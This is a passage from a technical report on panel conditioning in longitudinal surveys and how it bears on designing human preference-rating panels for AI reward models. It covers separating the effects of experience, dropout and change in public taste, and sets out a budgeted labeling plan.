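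Krueger and colleagues think nonresponse explains much of the growth in the bias. When a 1994 redesign moved the survey to computer-assisted interviews and changed some questions, nonresponse jumped by about two percentage points and the bias grew sharply. They estimate that nonresponse could account for up to 45% of that growth, but warn that a correlation over time doesn't establish the cause.

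Their comparison with other countries complicates this explanation, because the amount of nonresponse alone can't explain the differences between countries. In Canada, where nonresponse was just under 5% in 2005, the unemployment rate hardly varied across six monthly interviews, so repeated interviewing doesn't inevitably produce the American pattern. But Britain has more nonresponse than the US and less bias. In late 2010, only 63.5% of eligible British households responded at the first interview and 44.4% at the fifth. British unemployment declined by an average of 0.8% per interview, compared with 1.9% in the US after 1994. Removing the answers that British statisticians had carried forward from earlier interviews raised the decline to 1.3%, still below the American figure.

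The pattern persists among Americans who answered all eight times. Their unemployment index fell from 109.5 to 95.7 in data from 1994 to 2014. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) cites a 1970 result showing that selection can produce a false trend even in such a group, so the drop may not be due to conditioning. For example, someone who loses a job after ten months and has to move house never completes the eighth interview, while someone who was unemployed at the first interview and then found work often does. The people who complete all eight will then have less unemployment at the end than at the beginning, even if everyone answers truthfully.

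Ahn and Hamilton place more emphasis on the effect of being interviewed. They conclude that unemployed people feel some stigma and become less engaged with repeated contact, and that the first interview is therefore the best guide to unemployment. Krueger and colleagues leave open which interview is most accurate. In their tests, early interviews were somewhat better at predicting other signs of a weak economy, but a measure that weighted them more heavily performed no better overall than the official rate. The eight groups' rates rise and fall together closely, so the bias affects the measured level of unemployment much more than its changes over time.

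### How an interview can change later answers

*Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Warren and Halpern-Manners, 2012) argued that social scientists should worry more about conditioning. Later research has found that conditioning clearly affects how fast people go through a questionnaire but has little average effect on their answers to sensitive questions.

Answering yes to a survey question can lead to several more questions, so experienced respondents can shorten the interview by answering no. In the Current Population Survey (CPS), for example, jobless people who say they have looked for work must then explain what they did and whether they could start a job. Between 1994 and 2014, the share of people who said they had looked was 16% lower at the eighth interview than at the first, while the share not working was 2% higher. One would expect this pattern if people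 had learned to avoid the extra questions.

Krueger and colleagues doubt this explanation because the bias is also large among people who have just become unemployed. Someone who had a job last month wouldn't have been asked about job searching then. But their newly unemployed group also includes people who were previously outside the labor force, and who had been asked about it. One person can also answer for a whole household and learn the questions that way. The evidence therefore weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

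Experienced respondents also answer faster. *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2024) compared members of Germany's GESIS Panel with different amounts of experience. The largest difference it found was in speeding, or answering too fast to have considered the questions properly, which was 6.0 percentage points more common among highly experienced members than among those with little experience.

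**Forming opinions.** An interview may prompt people to think or talk about a subject they had ignored, so the next time they are asked, they may give an opinion instead of saying "don't know". Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, looked for conditioning in interviews from the 2006, 2008 and 2010 rounds of a large American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They compared returning and new participants in the same year. To reduce the effect of dropout, they limited both groups to people who stayed for a second interview. They found convincing evidence of conditioning in at least some questions, so the effect can last two years.

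**Gaining knowledge.** People who expect more questions about politics might start following the news. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, notes that conditioning can make estimates more accurate when people have had time to think about the subject. But if panel members come to know more than other people, their answers may become a worse guide to what the public knows.

Repeated interviews could build trust and lead people to admit unpopular opinions. They could also make people less candid by making them regret an admission, as when young people deny drug use they reported earlier. Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020), in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, combined 154 comparisons of experienced and new participants from 19 reports, all on sensitive questions. The average differences in both attitudes and behaviour were very small and not statistically significant.

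The average effect was close to zero, but a few of the studies found medium or large effects in opposite directions, which can cancel out in an average. About half of the comparisons involved people with only one previous interview, so the result is weak evidence about panels interviewed many times. The number of earlier interviews made no clear difference, but the effects were weaker when more time had passed since the last one.

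**Changing what people do.** Political scientists have long reported that people surveyed before an election become more likely to vote. The CPS gives no sign that monthly questions about work similarly push people into jobs, since the number employed was 1.4% lower at the eighth interview than at the first. Changes in behaviour are hard to study because most surveys only record what people say they did, so Burgard and colleagues' 116 comparisons about behaviour can't distinguish people who have quit smoking from those who no longer admit that they smoke.

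*Rotation group bias and the persistence of misclassification errors* (Feng, Hu and Sun, 2022) explains the higher unemployment reported at the first CPS interview with a model in which each answer depends on both the person's true situation and their previous answer. At the first interview, there is no previous answer to repeat. Under this model, a mistake at one interview can carry over into later ones and look like stability.

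### Which effects to expect from preference raters

None of these studies measured preference raters. Answering surveys and preference rating are most alike where the incentive is the same, and least alike where the survey effect depends on questions about a person's own life.

| Effect in surveys | Possible counterpart among raters | Strength of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding follow-up questions | Choosing "about the same" to skip a written justification | Strong if only clear choices need a justification, otherwise absent |
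| Speeding | Skimming long responses | Strong |
| Forming opinions | Developing firm views on tone, length or format | Moderate |
| Gaining knowledge | Learning to recognise typical AI mistakes | Weak, because raters receive instructions and often feedback |
| Changing candour | Choosing the answer the project seems to want | Weak on most prompts, moderate on political or intimate ones |
| Changing behaviour | Using chatbots differently outside the project | Weak |
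| Repeating an earlier answer | Making the same choice when a comparison returns | Strong, but only for repeated items |

Avoiding follow-up questions is the easiest of these effects to create by accident. Suppose a project requires raters to write a reason when they prefer one response, but not when they choose "about the same". On half of the comparisons, 90% of raters prefer the same response. The other half are closer, and only 60% do. At first the raters always pick a response, and 75% of their choices match the majority's. A month later, they choose "about the same" on half of the close comparisons to avoid writing a reason. The match among the remaining choices rises to 80%, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer who discards the ties might mistake this for better rating. Asking for a reason after a random tenth of all answers, including ties, would remove the incentive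 to choose "about the same".

Surveys are only a moderately good guide to how raters' opinions will change, because most survey questions concern subjects that people meet elsewhere, such as taxes or religion. Few people have thought about how many bullet points an answer should have, so a labeling project may shape their views more than an interview would. In Markiewicz and colleagues' interviews, raters had become more critical of AI-written text, which fits this possibility. Surveys are a poor guide to how much raters will learn, mainly because labeling projects usually train their raters, while interviewers don't try to teach respondents anything.

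Raters also answer far more often than survey respondents. A CPS household completes eight interviews in sixteen months, while a member of the standing panel in the ten-week example answers the same question 500 times. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022) distinguish learning how a survey works from learning the content of its questions, and note that conditioning is most likely when interviews are close together. Raters mostly see new content each time, so they have little chance to remember particular answers, but they can easily learn how the task works, including how little effort it requires. The small average effects in surveys are therefore weak evidence that conditioning will be small among raters.

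Limiting raters to a few sessions might not prevent repetition from changing their answers. In the CPS after 1994, almost 60% of the fall in the unemployment index between the first and eighth interviews had happened by the third. If raters changed at a similar pace, a panel that replaced them after three sessions would still show much of the effect. Only fresh raters would avoid it, provided they are new to this kind of work. But a first answer isn't always the best one, since Burgard and colleagues point out that experienced participants may understand the questions better.

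Longer breaks between sessions would probably reduce conditioning, but a project could lose some of its raters. Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis (2025), in *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel*, followed 11,976 members of a British online panel until they first failed to answer an invitation. People were more likely to drop out of a survey round if more days had passed since the last invitation, or if earlier surveys had been long or unenjoyable. The researchers did not assign the gaps at random, so the gaps may not have caused the losses. A labeling project could test this with its own raters by randomly giving some a week off and others a month, then recording who returns and how their answers have changed.

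## Separating the effect of repeated rating from real change and dropout

Suppose a standing panel of 1,000 raters chooses the longer of two responses 60% of the time in January and 50% in June. Months of rating may have changed their taste, as panel conditioning in surveys suggests. The models may have changed, so that the shorter responses left out less in June than in January. The panel, like the public, may have grown tired of long answers. Or the raters who liked long answers may have quit. A developer who wants to please users should follow a change in public taste, but not a change caused by the rating work itself.

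Long records of a rater's answers can show that the rater has changed without showing why. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on the answers people gave in one session and tracked the models' errors on later questions. The error rate should stay level if a person is merely inconsistent, but rise with time if their preferences change. For one group of participants, it rose significantly after training on three of four sessions. Those participants may have reconsidered the questions, learned from the task or become bored.

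### Three explanations for the same figures

Okubo, in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (September 2026), writes a cohort's average answer in a given period as a sum of three parts:

average answer = period effect + cohort effect + c(tenure).

The period effect covers anything that shifts everyone's answers in a particular month. The cohort effect is a lasting difference between people who joined at different times, perhaps because the vendor began advertising somewhere else. The last part, panel conditioning, is the effect of earlier sessions, so c(1) = 0 for a first-time rater. In this model, experience has the same effect in every month and cohort and, for now, nobody drops out.

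The difficulty is that tenure = period − entry period + 1. Anyone who knows the month and when a cohort joined also knows its tenure, so the three parts can't vary independently. Demographers have the same problem with age, birth year and calendar year. Suppose three cohorts join a month apart, rate once a month and choose the longer response this often:

| Cohort | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
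|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in month 1 | 60% | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| Joined in month 2 | – | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| Joined in month 3 | – | – | 60% | 59% |

It looks as if each session lowers the rate by one point. But all three of these explanations fit every figure exactly:

| Explanation | Change in everyone, per month | Each cohort compared with the one before | Effect of each further session |
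|---|---|---|---|
| Only experience matters | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Experience has no effect | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Experience matters twice as much | +1 | −1 | −2 |

In the second explanation, the public's taste for long answers falls by a point a month, but each new cohort likes them one point more than the last, so newcomers always start at 60%. That would be a coincidence, but the data can't rule it out. In general, a developer can pick any number m, add m × (tenure − 1) to the conditioning effect and m × (entry period − 1) to the cohort effect, subtract m × (period − 1) from the period effect, and get the same table. Recruiting more raters makes the figures more precise but doesn't help the developer choose between the explanations.

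### What the recruitment schedule reveals

The data do show whether the effect of experience speeds up or slows down. Between months 2 and 3, the first cohort goes from its second session to its third, while the second cohort goes from its first to its second. Both live through the same change in the period effect, and each cohort is compared with itself, so subtracting one change from the other leaves

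[c(3) − c(2)] − [c(2) − c(1)].

If the first cohort falls by one point and the second by three, the effect of a further session has changed by two points. The effects of the earlier and later sessions could be −3 and −1, −2 and 0, or 0 and +2. A steady pace in later sessions doesn't show that conditioning has stopped, since a constant effect of −1 per session would look the same. A developer can resolve this ambiguity by assuming that conditioning stops after, say, the fifth session, but the data can't confirm that assumption. Each label also has to include when the rater joined, because a monthly average across cohorts hides even the change in the effect between sessions.

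Recruiting new cohorts at regular intervals longer than the gap between sessions hides further patterns. Suppose raters work monthly but new cohorts join only in months 1, 3 and 5. In even-numbered months, everyone is at an even-numbered session. If the vendor sends feedback before every second session and this briefly makes raters prefer shorter answers, the preferred length will dip in months 2, 4 and 6, as it would if something had affected the whole public in those months. The schedule can also hide an early slowdown in the effect of repeated rating. No cohort moves from its first to its second session while another moves from its second to its third, so the developer can compare the change between sessions 1 and 2 with the change between sessions 3 and 4, but not with the change between sessions 2 and 3.

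With recruitment every d periods and long enough follow-up, the data cannot determine d features of the conditioning path, namely the straight-line trend and d − 1 repeating patterns. In *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (October 2026), Okubo applies this to a Japanese panel that recruited people at waves 1, 5 and 13. The gaps are all multiples of four, so four features remain undetermined. Adding a cohort at wave 21 would leave all four undetermined, while adding one at wave 20 would leave only the straight-line trend undetermined by wave 23. A project team can do this calculation before recruiting anyone.

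With a planned break in the schedule, researchers can tell whether answers shift with each session or with each month that passes, which they can't do when sessions are evenly spaced. In the Current Population Survey, one month separates the first and second interviews, and nine months separate the fourth and fifth. If every interview shifts answers by the same amount, the shift should be the same across both gaps, but if it grows steadily by the month, it should be nine times as large across the longer one. Okubo proves that this schedule can distinguish the two patterns if the data include at least ten consecutive monthly cohorts. A labeling project could use the same schedule, although raters who lose their habits during a long break would fit neither pattern.

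The simplest way to resolve the straight-line ambiguity is to assume that all cohorts are alike, which leaves only the first explanation in the table. Newcomers choose the longer response 60% of the time every month, so nothing outside the panel has changed, and experience must explain the decline within each cohort. If successive cohorts might differ by up to 0.2 points, the effect of experience by the fourth session lies between −2.4 and −3.6 points. Assuming equal cohorts doesn't identify the repeating patterns, though, because those involve only the period and tenure terms. A developer can make cohorts alike by recruiting everyone at once and assigning start months at random, but some people will take other work while they wait.

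The effects of the project's own changes can also be mistaken for effects of repeated rating. If all raters get a new interface on the same day, its effect is part of the period effect. If the most experienced raters get it first, no analysis of those labels can separate its effect from that of experience. Giving it to a random half of each cohort avoids the problem, because both halves have the same tenure.

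### New raters as a comparison group

A refreshment sample offers a more direct check. In June, the developer recruits new people from the same population and shows them the same comparison as the panel. Because both groups rate it in the same month, a change in public taste affects both and cancels out when their ratings are compared. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) points out that a rotating panel routinely supplies such newcomers.

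Statisticians first valued these samples as a way to correct for dropout. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* uses newcomers to make this correction, assuming that an earlier interview doesn't change later answers. Research on conditioning has often assumed instead that dropout is harmless, but a labeling project can't safely make either assumption.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 raters have left by June. On one comparison, 52% of the remaining 800 choose the longer response, against 58% of newcomers. If the newcomers represent the population from which the panel came, then

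stayers' average − newcomers' average = effect of experience on stayers + effect of dropout.

The effect of dropout is the difference between the answers the stayers would have given as first-time raters and those the whole original panel would have given. Experience could account for the entire six-point gap, but so could dropout if 82% of the 200 who left would have chosen the longer response (0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 82% = 58%).

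Okubo shows that following a panel for more sessions does not narrow the range of possible conditioning effects unless the researcher assumes something about how dropout at one session relates to dropout at another. This assumption is needed even with data on when people left and how they answered at entry.

### How much uncertainty dropout creates

Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007), in *Can I Use a Panel?*, worked out the widest possible range for a question with two answers. They published the method in 2011 as *Nonparametric tests of panel conditioning and attrition bias*. The method addresses how experience would have changed the average of the whole original panel if nobody had left.

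In the example, 41.6% of the original 1,000 raters stayed and chose the longer response in June. The full panel's figure would be 41.6% if none of the 200 missing raters would have chosen it, and 61.6% if all of them would have. Subtracting the newcomers' 58% puts the effect of experience between −16.4 and +3.6 points, a range 20 points wide because 20% of the panel left. For the stayers alone, the effect lies between −20.5 and +4.5 points. That range is 25 points wide, which is the dropout rate (20%) divided by the share who stayed (80%).

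Without further assumptions, the developer could prove that experience had lowered the rate only if the stayers' figure fell below 47.5%, with an extra margin for sampling error. If a panel lost 5% of its members every week, the range would be 40 points wide after ten weeks, and only very large effects could be proved.

Two examples from a Dutch internet panel show how much the dropout rate matters. In the first, Das and colleagues asked people whether they knew what campylobacter, a cause of food poisoning, was. Two years later, 28.1% of returning members said they did, compared with 21.9% of newcomers. But 18.8% of the original members had left, so the effect on the whole panel could be anywhere from 0.9 to 19.7 points, or even zero given sampling error. In the second, they asked whether people had heard of a pension-information foundation. A year later, the gap was smaller, 16.5% against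 11.3%, but only 10.7% had left, so the range was 3.4 to 14.2 points, with the lower end significantly above zero.

Short intervals keep the range narrow, but sampling error may then be the larger problem. When Das and colleagues asked a panel twice within about a month about Turkey joining the European Union, only 2.4% of the panel left in between. The range was 2.4 points wide, but each point estimate of the conditioning effect had a standard error of about 2.2 points.

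### Comparing only the raters who stayed

A developer might ignore the 200 who left and follow the other 800 from January to June. This keeps the membership constant, but their answers still reflect any change in the public, and whether people stay may depend on how their views or circumstances change. For instance, the fall in US unemployment between the first and eighth interviews also appeared among people who completed all eight.

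A more careful method, survival matching, compares people who stayed with newcomers who go on to complete the same number of further sessions. Halpern-Manners and colleagues used it on the General Social Survey. Okubo shows that it can still fail, because the two groups decide whether to return at different times relative to the comparison.

Suppose experience has no effect on raters' choices, but one rater in five is tired on any given day. Tired raters choose the longer response 40% of the time and the others 65%, for an average of 60%. Half of the tired raters quit after the session, and nobody else does. On the day of the comparison, a fifth of the returning panel members are tired as usual, so the group chooses the longer response 60% of the time. The comparison includes only newcomers who will come back, which excludes half of the tired ones, and the remaining newcomers choose the longer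 response 62.2% of the time. Experience therefore appears to lower the rate by 2.2 points.

Requiring both groups to return for one more session fixes this. The panel then also loses half of that day's tired raters, and both groups average 62.2%. Okubo simulated dropout that depends on a passing state such as tiredness. With ordinary matching, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 53% of the time, compared with 95% of the time when both groups had to return for one more session. But this method assumes that people leave for the same reasons throughout. When the simulated reasons changed over time, its intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time. A pay cut in May could therefore make a comparison in June unreliable by changing why raters leave.

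### What frozen comparisons add

When survey researchers repeat a question about unemployment, the answers may change because unemployment has changed. A language model developer can avoid this problem by storing a prompt with its two responses and showing exactly the same comparison to every cohort, even if the models change every few weeks. Any change in the answers to this anchor item must then come from the people, their surroundings or the way the project presents the task.

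If public taste and the project's procedures also stayed the same, the period effect on anchor items would be flat. That would resolve the straight-line ambiguity and reveal the repeating patterns, even if cohorts differed. In the three-cohort table, only the first explanation has a flat period effect. If raters were recruited every second month, a dip in the even months would then have to come from the even-numbered sessions.

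Public taste probably changes over time, so anchors are most useful together with newcomers. Suppose the comparison in the refreshment example is an anchor that all 1,000 raters also judged in January, when 60% chose the longer response. Of the 800 who stayed, 58% chose it in January. The developer can now divide the panel's fall from 60% to 50% into four parts.

| Comparison | Fall in points | Likely cause | Assumption |
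|---|---|---|---|
| Panel in June: anchor (52%) and current pairs (50%) | 2 | Newer responses | The anchor and January's ordinary pairs are alike, and experience affects anchors and current pairs equally |
| Anchor: full panel in January (60%) and newcomers in June (58%) | 2 | Change in the public | Both groups represent the same population |
| Anchor in January: full panel (60%) and later stayers (58%) | 2 | Dropout | The stayers' difference from the full panel is the same in June |
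| Remainder | 4 | Experience | All of the above |

The dropout row uses what Okubo calls an entry-wave correction, which requires the same question at entry and at the later session. Anchors meet this requirement by design. The correction works if stayers and leavers differ in tastes that stay the same over time. If tired raters quit, it produces the same false 2.2-point fall as ordinary survival matching, so agreement between the two methods doesn't show that the estimate is right. Without the assumption in the dropout row, the developer has only the 20-point range.

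These figures also ignore sampling error. With 1,000 raters in January and 1,000 newcomers in June, the two-point change in the public would have a standard error of about 2.2 points on a single anchor. A project would need to average over many anchors to measure differences this small.

### What anchors leave open

An anchor keeps the responses fixed, but people go on using AI elsewhere, which could change how they rate. Arena's voting log gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Chen and colleagues studied votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, although visitors kept writing new prompts. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts'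 language, subject and difficulty.

People casting their first recorded vote were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points per month, so practice on the site can't fully explain the increase in harshness. These people may have come to expect more after using better models elsewhere, though some were probably returning visitors with a new network address.

Regular voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, 0.65 points more than first-time voters. The regulars' trend combines the period effect with the effect of experience on the site, while the first-time voters' trend combines the period effect with differences between cohorts. The 0.65-point difference is therefore the effect of experience minus the change from one cohort to the next. It measures experience alone only if later arrivals are otherwise like earlier ones, and if the regulars, who choose to keep voting, respond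 to the outside world as other visitors do.

Choices between two responses may be steadier than judgements of whether either is good enough. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with a margin of error of 1.9 points over the whole period. This is encouraging for anchors that ask only which response is better, but people's preference for length or bullet points could still change without affecting how often the stronger model wins.

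Experiments provide some evidence that using AI can itself change preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the shift may have been brief. Choosing whom to confide in is also quite different from choosing between two responses.

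Comparing the panel with newcomers corrects for outside experience with AI only if both groups have had the same amount. People who sign up for labeling work in June may use chatbots more than those who signed up in January, or may have just finished another company's project. Asking both groups how often they use AI, and for what, would reveal obvious differences. If working on the project leads raters to use chatbots more at home, the comparison will attribute any resulting change in their ratings to repeated rating, which is in a sense correct because the project caused the extra use.

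Raters who see an anchor again may remember their answer, so a project should divide its anchors into several sets, use every set each month, and never show a rater the same set twice. Prompts about current events make poor anchors because a response that was accurate in January may be wrong by June. Old responses may also look clumsy beside newer ones. On Arena, however, voters who saw stronger models in one comparison were not harsher in the next, which suggests that immediate contrast is a small problem, at least for that kind of judgement. Anchors made from old responses also won't show whether raters have learned to spot the typical faults of new models.

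A developer can also use anchors to correct for drift without knowing its cause. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from some frozen pairs and subtracted it from the votes on others. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction makes labels from different months more comparable, but it removes real changes in public taste along with the effects of experience and dropout. In the January–June example, a full correction would return the anchor to 60%, but a reward model meant for June's users should aim for 58%, the rate at which newcomers in June chose the longer response.

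## Combining fresh and returning raters on a fixed budget

Anchors, newcomers and repeated comparisons all use labels that a developer could have collected on new prompts. New raters also cost money to find, screen and train before they label anything. On a fixed budget, the developer therefore has to decide how many labels to ask of each person, and then how many of those labels to use for checking the raters.

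### The cheapest number of labels per rater

Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomise whole clinics instead of patients. In *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) note that adding a clinic can cost far more than adding a patient. They measure the precision lost because patients in the same clinic tend to be similar with the design effect used earlier for raters, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The UN Statistics Division describes the cost of a household survey as a fixed sum plus a cost per area visited and a cost per household.

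For preference labels, let C be the cost of recruiting and training one rater, c the cost of one label, R the number of raters and m the number of labels each gives. Leaving aside fixed costs, the project costs R(C + cm). The variance of the average label is (σ²(rater) + σ²(noise)/m)/R, where noise here includes session effects. Multiplying the two removes R:

cost × variance = Cσ²(rater) + cσ²(noise) + cmσ²(rater) + Cσ²(noise)/m.

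Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m* = √[(C/c) × (σ²(noise)/σ²(rater))].

*Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials* (2026) derives a square-root rule of the same form for clinical trials. If ρ is 0.05, the variance ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If a rater also costs $20 to recruit and train and a label costs $1, m* is √(20 × 19), or about 19. The table shows what $40,000 buys at these prices.

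| Labels per rater | Raters | Labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,905 | 1,905 | 1,905 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 6,670 |
| 10 | 1,333 | 13,333 | 9,200 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10,260 |
| 40 | 667 | 26,667 | 9,040 |
| 100 | 333 | 33,333 | 5,600 |
| 500 | 77 | 38,462 | 1,480 |

Collecting 10 to 40 labels per rater comes within about 12% of the best result, so a developer doesn't need to know ρ precisely. A large error in estimating ρ does matter, because m* rises to about 44 if ρ is 0.01 and falls to about nine if ρ is 0.2.

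Some real projects collect many more labels from each rater. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained raters for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at a reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. That comes to roughly 4,000 labels per rater or more. Even if training one rater had cost $2,000 and each label $0.40, the formula would suggest only about 310 labels per rater at a ρ of 0.05. A team of 20 suits judgments of correctness, where raters hardly differ. On a matter of taste with that ρ, the team's labels could never carry more information than 400 independent ones.

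### Averages, individuals and trends

The formula above applies to an average preference. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* gives an error bound for a reward model that has to work for new people. This bound also combines variation within and between raters, and for a fixed number of labels it is lowest with only one label per rater. It ignores recruitment costs, and the formula above gives the same answer when C is zero.

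A developer who wants to learn one person's taste needs more labels from that person. Under the partial pooling described earlier, a rater's own average over m labels gets a weight of mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). At a ρ of 0.05, that weight reaches 50% with 19 labels and 80% with 76. These figures are for a single taste, such as a preference for length, and a model that learns several tastes at once has more to estimate.

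Some published results suggest that far fewer labels can be enough, but others conflict with them. *P-GenRM* (2026) predicts choices with 59.8% accuracy from one earlier preference per user, 64.6% from two and 72.7% from three, with no further gain from a fourth. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), fewer than ten answers from a new person improved a measure of ranking accuracy by 10–15% over a shared reward model, while a separate model for each user did poorly. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* adapted its model with 30 labels, but its 500 test users were artificial and each either liked or disliked 13 features, which makes them more distinct than most people. Eldagla and colleagues, however, found no gain from using up to 50 comparisons from each real Community Alignment rater. It would be wise to test whether long histories improve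 personalisation before paying for them.

For a trend, the same raters should return, since their stable tastes cancel out. Session effects then take the place of rater differences in the formula, and the recruitment cost covers both dates:

m* per date = √[(C/2c) × (σ²(noise)/σ²(session))].

Noise here excludes session effects. With the invented variances from the ten-week project, the calculation gives about 19 labels per person on each of the two dates, or 38 in total. It assumes that rating experience doesn't change anyone's answers, so the trend still needs checking against new raters.

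### More raters per comparison or more comparisons

A developer must also decide how many people should judge each comparison. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using three datasets that record who gave each label. In one, 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In another, 17,280 raters judged the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments, with the same raters labeling all the comments in a batch of 20. The researchers repeatedly sampled the real labels and simulated two models, one matching the human answers and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then looked for the smallest number of labels needed to show that the first model was significantly better.

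When Pandita and colleagues drew raters separately for each toxicity comment, ignoring that the same people had judged a whole batch, 500 labels were enough for every measure except precision. When they kept batches and raters together, four of those measures required 2,500 labels and three required 1,000. The fivefold increase for the first four is approximate because they tested only certain totals, and the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Still, an analyst who ignores rater identities will think a dataset more conclusive than it is.

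The best number of raters per item depended on what the researchers wanted to measure. On the safety conversations, measures that compare the full spread of human answers worked with 1,000 labels in total, but required 100 raters per conversation. On the toxicity comments, accuracy against the most common answer required only one rater per comment.

This helps reconcile the study with two others that recommend spreading labels thinly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated 15 budgets for labeling emotions in conversation, and spreading the labels across items beat concentrating them in all 15, significantly in 14. On each of its three datasets, a second extra vote on an item improved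 predictions about a third as much as the first, or slightly more. One label per item therefore suits a ranking or an average, but a developer who wants to know how divided people are needs many raters on some items.

For preference labels, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) indicates roughly how many raters each item needs. On a scale where 1 means a new group of raters would reproduce the scores exactly, one rater's judgement of text had a reliability of 0.24. Three or four raters together reached the conventional threshold for moderate reliability, and about nine reached 0.74.

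The choice of responses shown to raters also matters. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing pairs adaptively, based on what earlier answers left uncertain, produced better data than random pairs when labels were scarce. A more basic problem is that raters can't show a preference for a kind of response they never see, however many raters there are. While preparing Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

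### A worked plan for 20,000 labels

The following plan is hypothetical, and its prices are assumed. It keeps the $20 recruitment cost and the $1 price per label. With 1,000 raters, the basic cost is $40,000. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 to $90 an hour, which is $0.93 to $3 per label at two minutes per comparison, so $1 is realistic but at the low end.

The project lasts 13 weeks. In each of the first ten weeks, a cohort of 50 panel raters joins, and each member completes four weekly sessions of eight comparisons. From week 4 to week 13, another 50 fresh raters join each week and complete one session each, so they can be compared with the 50 panel members who are in their fourth session that week. Everyone signs up on the same terms, for one to four sessions, and learns after the first whether there will be more.

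| Element | Size | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered panel, at most four sessions | 500 raters, 16,000 labels | $26,000 | How choices change from session to session, and how individuals differ |
| Fresh comparison group | 500 raters, 4,000 labels | $14,000 | What newcomers choose in the same week as experienced raters |
| Anchor items | 1 per session, 2,500 labels | $2,500 of the above | Whether choices change when the responses stay the same |
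| Shared comparisons | 100 pairs, 10 panel raters each | $1,000 of the above | How often different people disagree |
| Hidden repeats | 2 per panel rater, 1,000 labels | $1,000 of the above | How often a person gives the same answer again |
| Random order | Every session | $500 for software | Whether tiredness or earlier items affect answers |
| Rater codes and time stamps | Every label | $1,500 for secure storage | Who changed, and when |

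The remaining 15,500 labels go to new comparisons, one label each. All comparisons offer "about the same" as an answer.

New cohorts join every week because longer gaps between cohorts can hide patterns in the effect of experience. From week 4 to week 10, each of the four panel sessions has the same number of raters. Okubo notes that this balance keeps the effect of experience constant in the overall average. To measure the effect, the project has to store the session number with each label.

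The 40 anchors are split into four sets, and each panel rater sees one anchor per session, from a different set each time. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses the same method to monitor AI judges, inserting an item from a fixed set at regular intervals. With human raters, it is better to vary the anchors' positions, since people might recognize anchors that appear in a regular pattern.

Each panel rater judges two of the shared comparisons in the first session, then judges one again after a week and the other after three weeks, with the responses swapped for half of the raters. Comparing the two intervals gives a rough check on whether raters remember their earlier answers. After a much longer interval, raters may also judge differently. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated some images again after six months and agreed moderately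 with their earlier scores (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). Several scores fell because the rater now noticed errors, such as an implausible guide dog, so some of the changes were corrections.

When comparisons appear in random order, a change in a rater's standard during a session affects every type of comparison alike. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that this protects differences between types better than the overall rates. Storing the order also lets researchers detect changes within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) draws on image labels from 2,571 people who each classified 200 pictures. Because the data include the order and response times, the researchers could see that one person was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then became much less accurate, a change that an average for the whole session would have hidden.

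Two further costs, dropout and unusable labels, are easy to forget. If 5% of the panel leaves after each session, the project loses about 1,160 labels, and recruiting fresh raters to replace them adds roughly $2,900. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks and similar problems. At that rate, 20,000 usable labels would require collecting about 23,700, adding at least $3,700. With these reserves and the software, the total is close to $49,000.

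The plan also gives up some precision. Because panel raters give 32 labels each and fresh raters give eight, the 20,000 labels are worth about 9,200 independent ones with the best weighting, compared with 10,260 if everyone gave 20. In exchange, the developer can measure the difference between newcomers and fourth-session raters to within about 2.6 percentage points, for a feature that appears in every comparison. The anchors measure a change in public taste over the project only to within about eight points, and halving that margin would take another 7,500 labels away from new comparisons. A developer mainly interested in trends should move those labels to the anchors or run the project for longer.

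### Analysing the labels

Before fitting anything, the developer sets aside all labels from a random fifth of the raters and all labels from weeks 12 and 13. This allows separate tests on new raters, later weeks, and new raters in later weeks.

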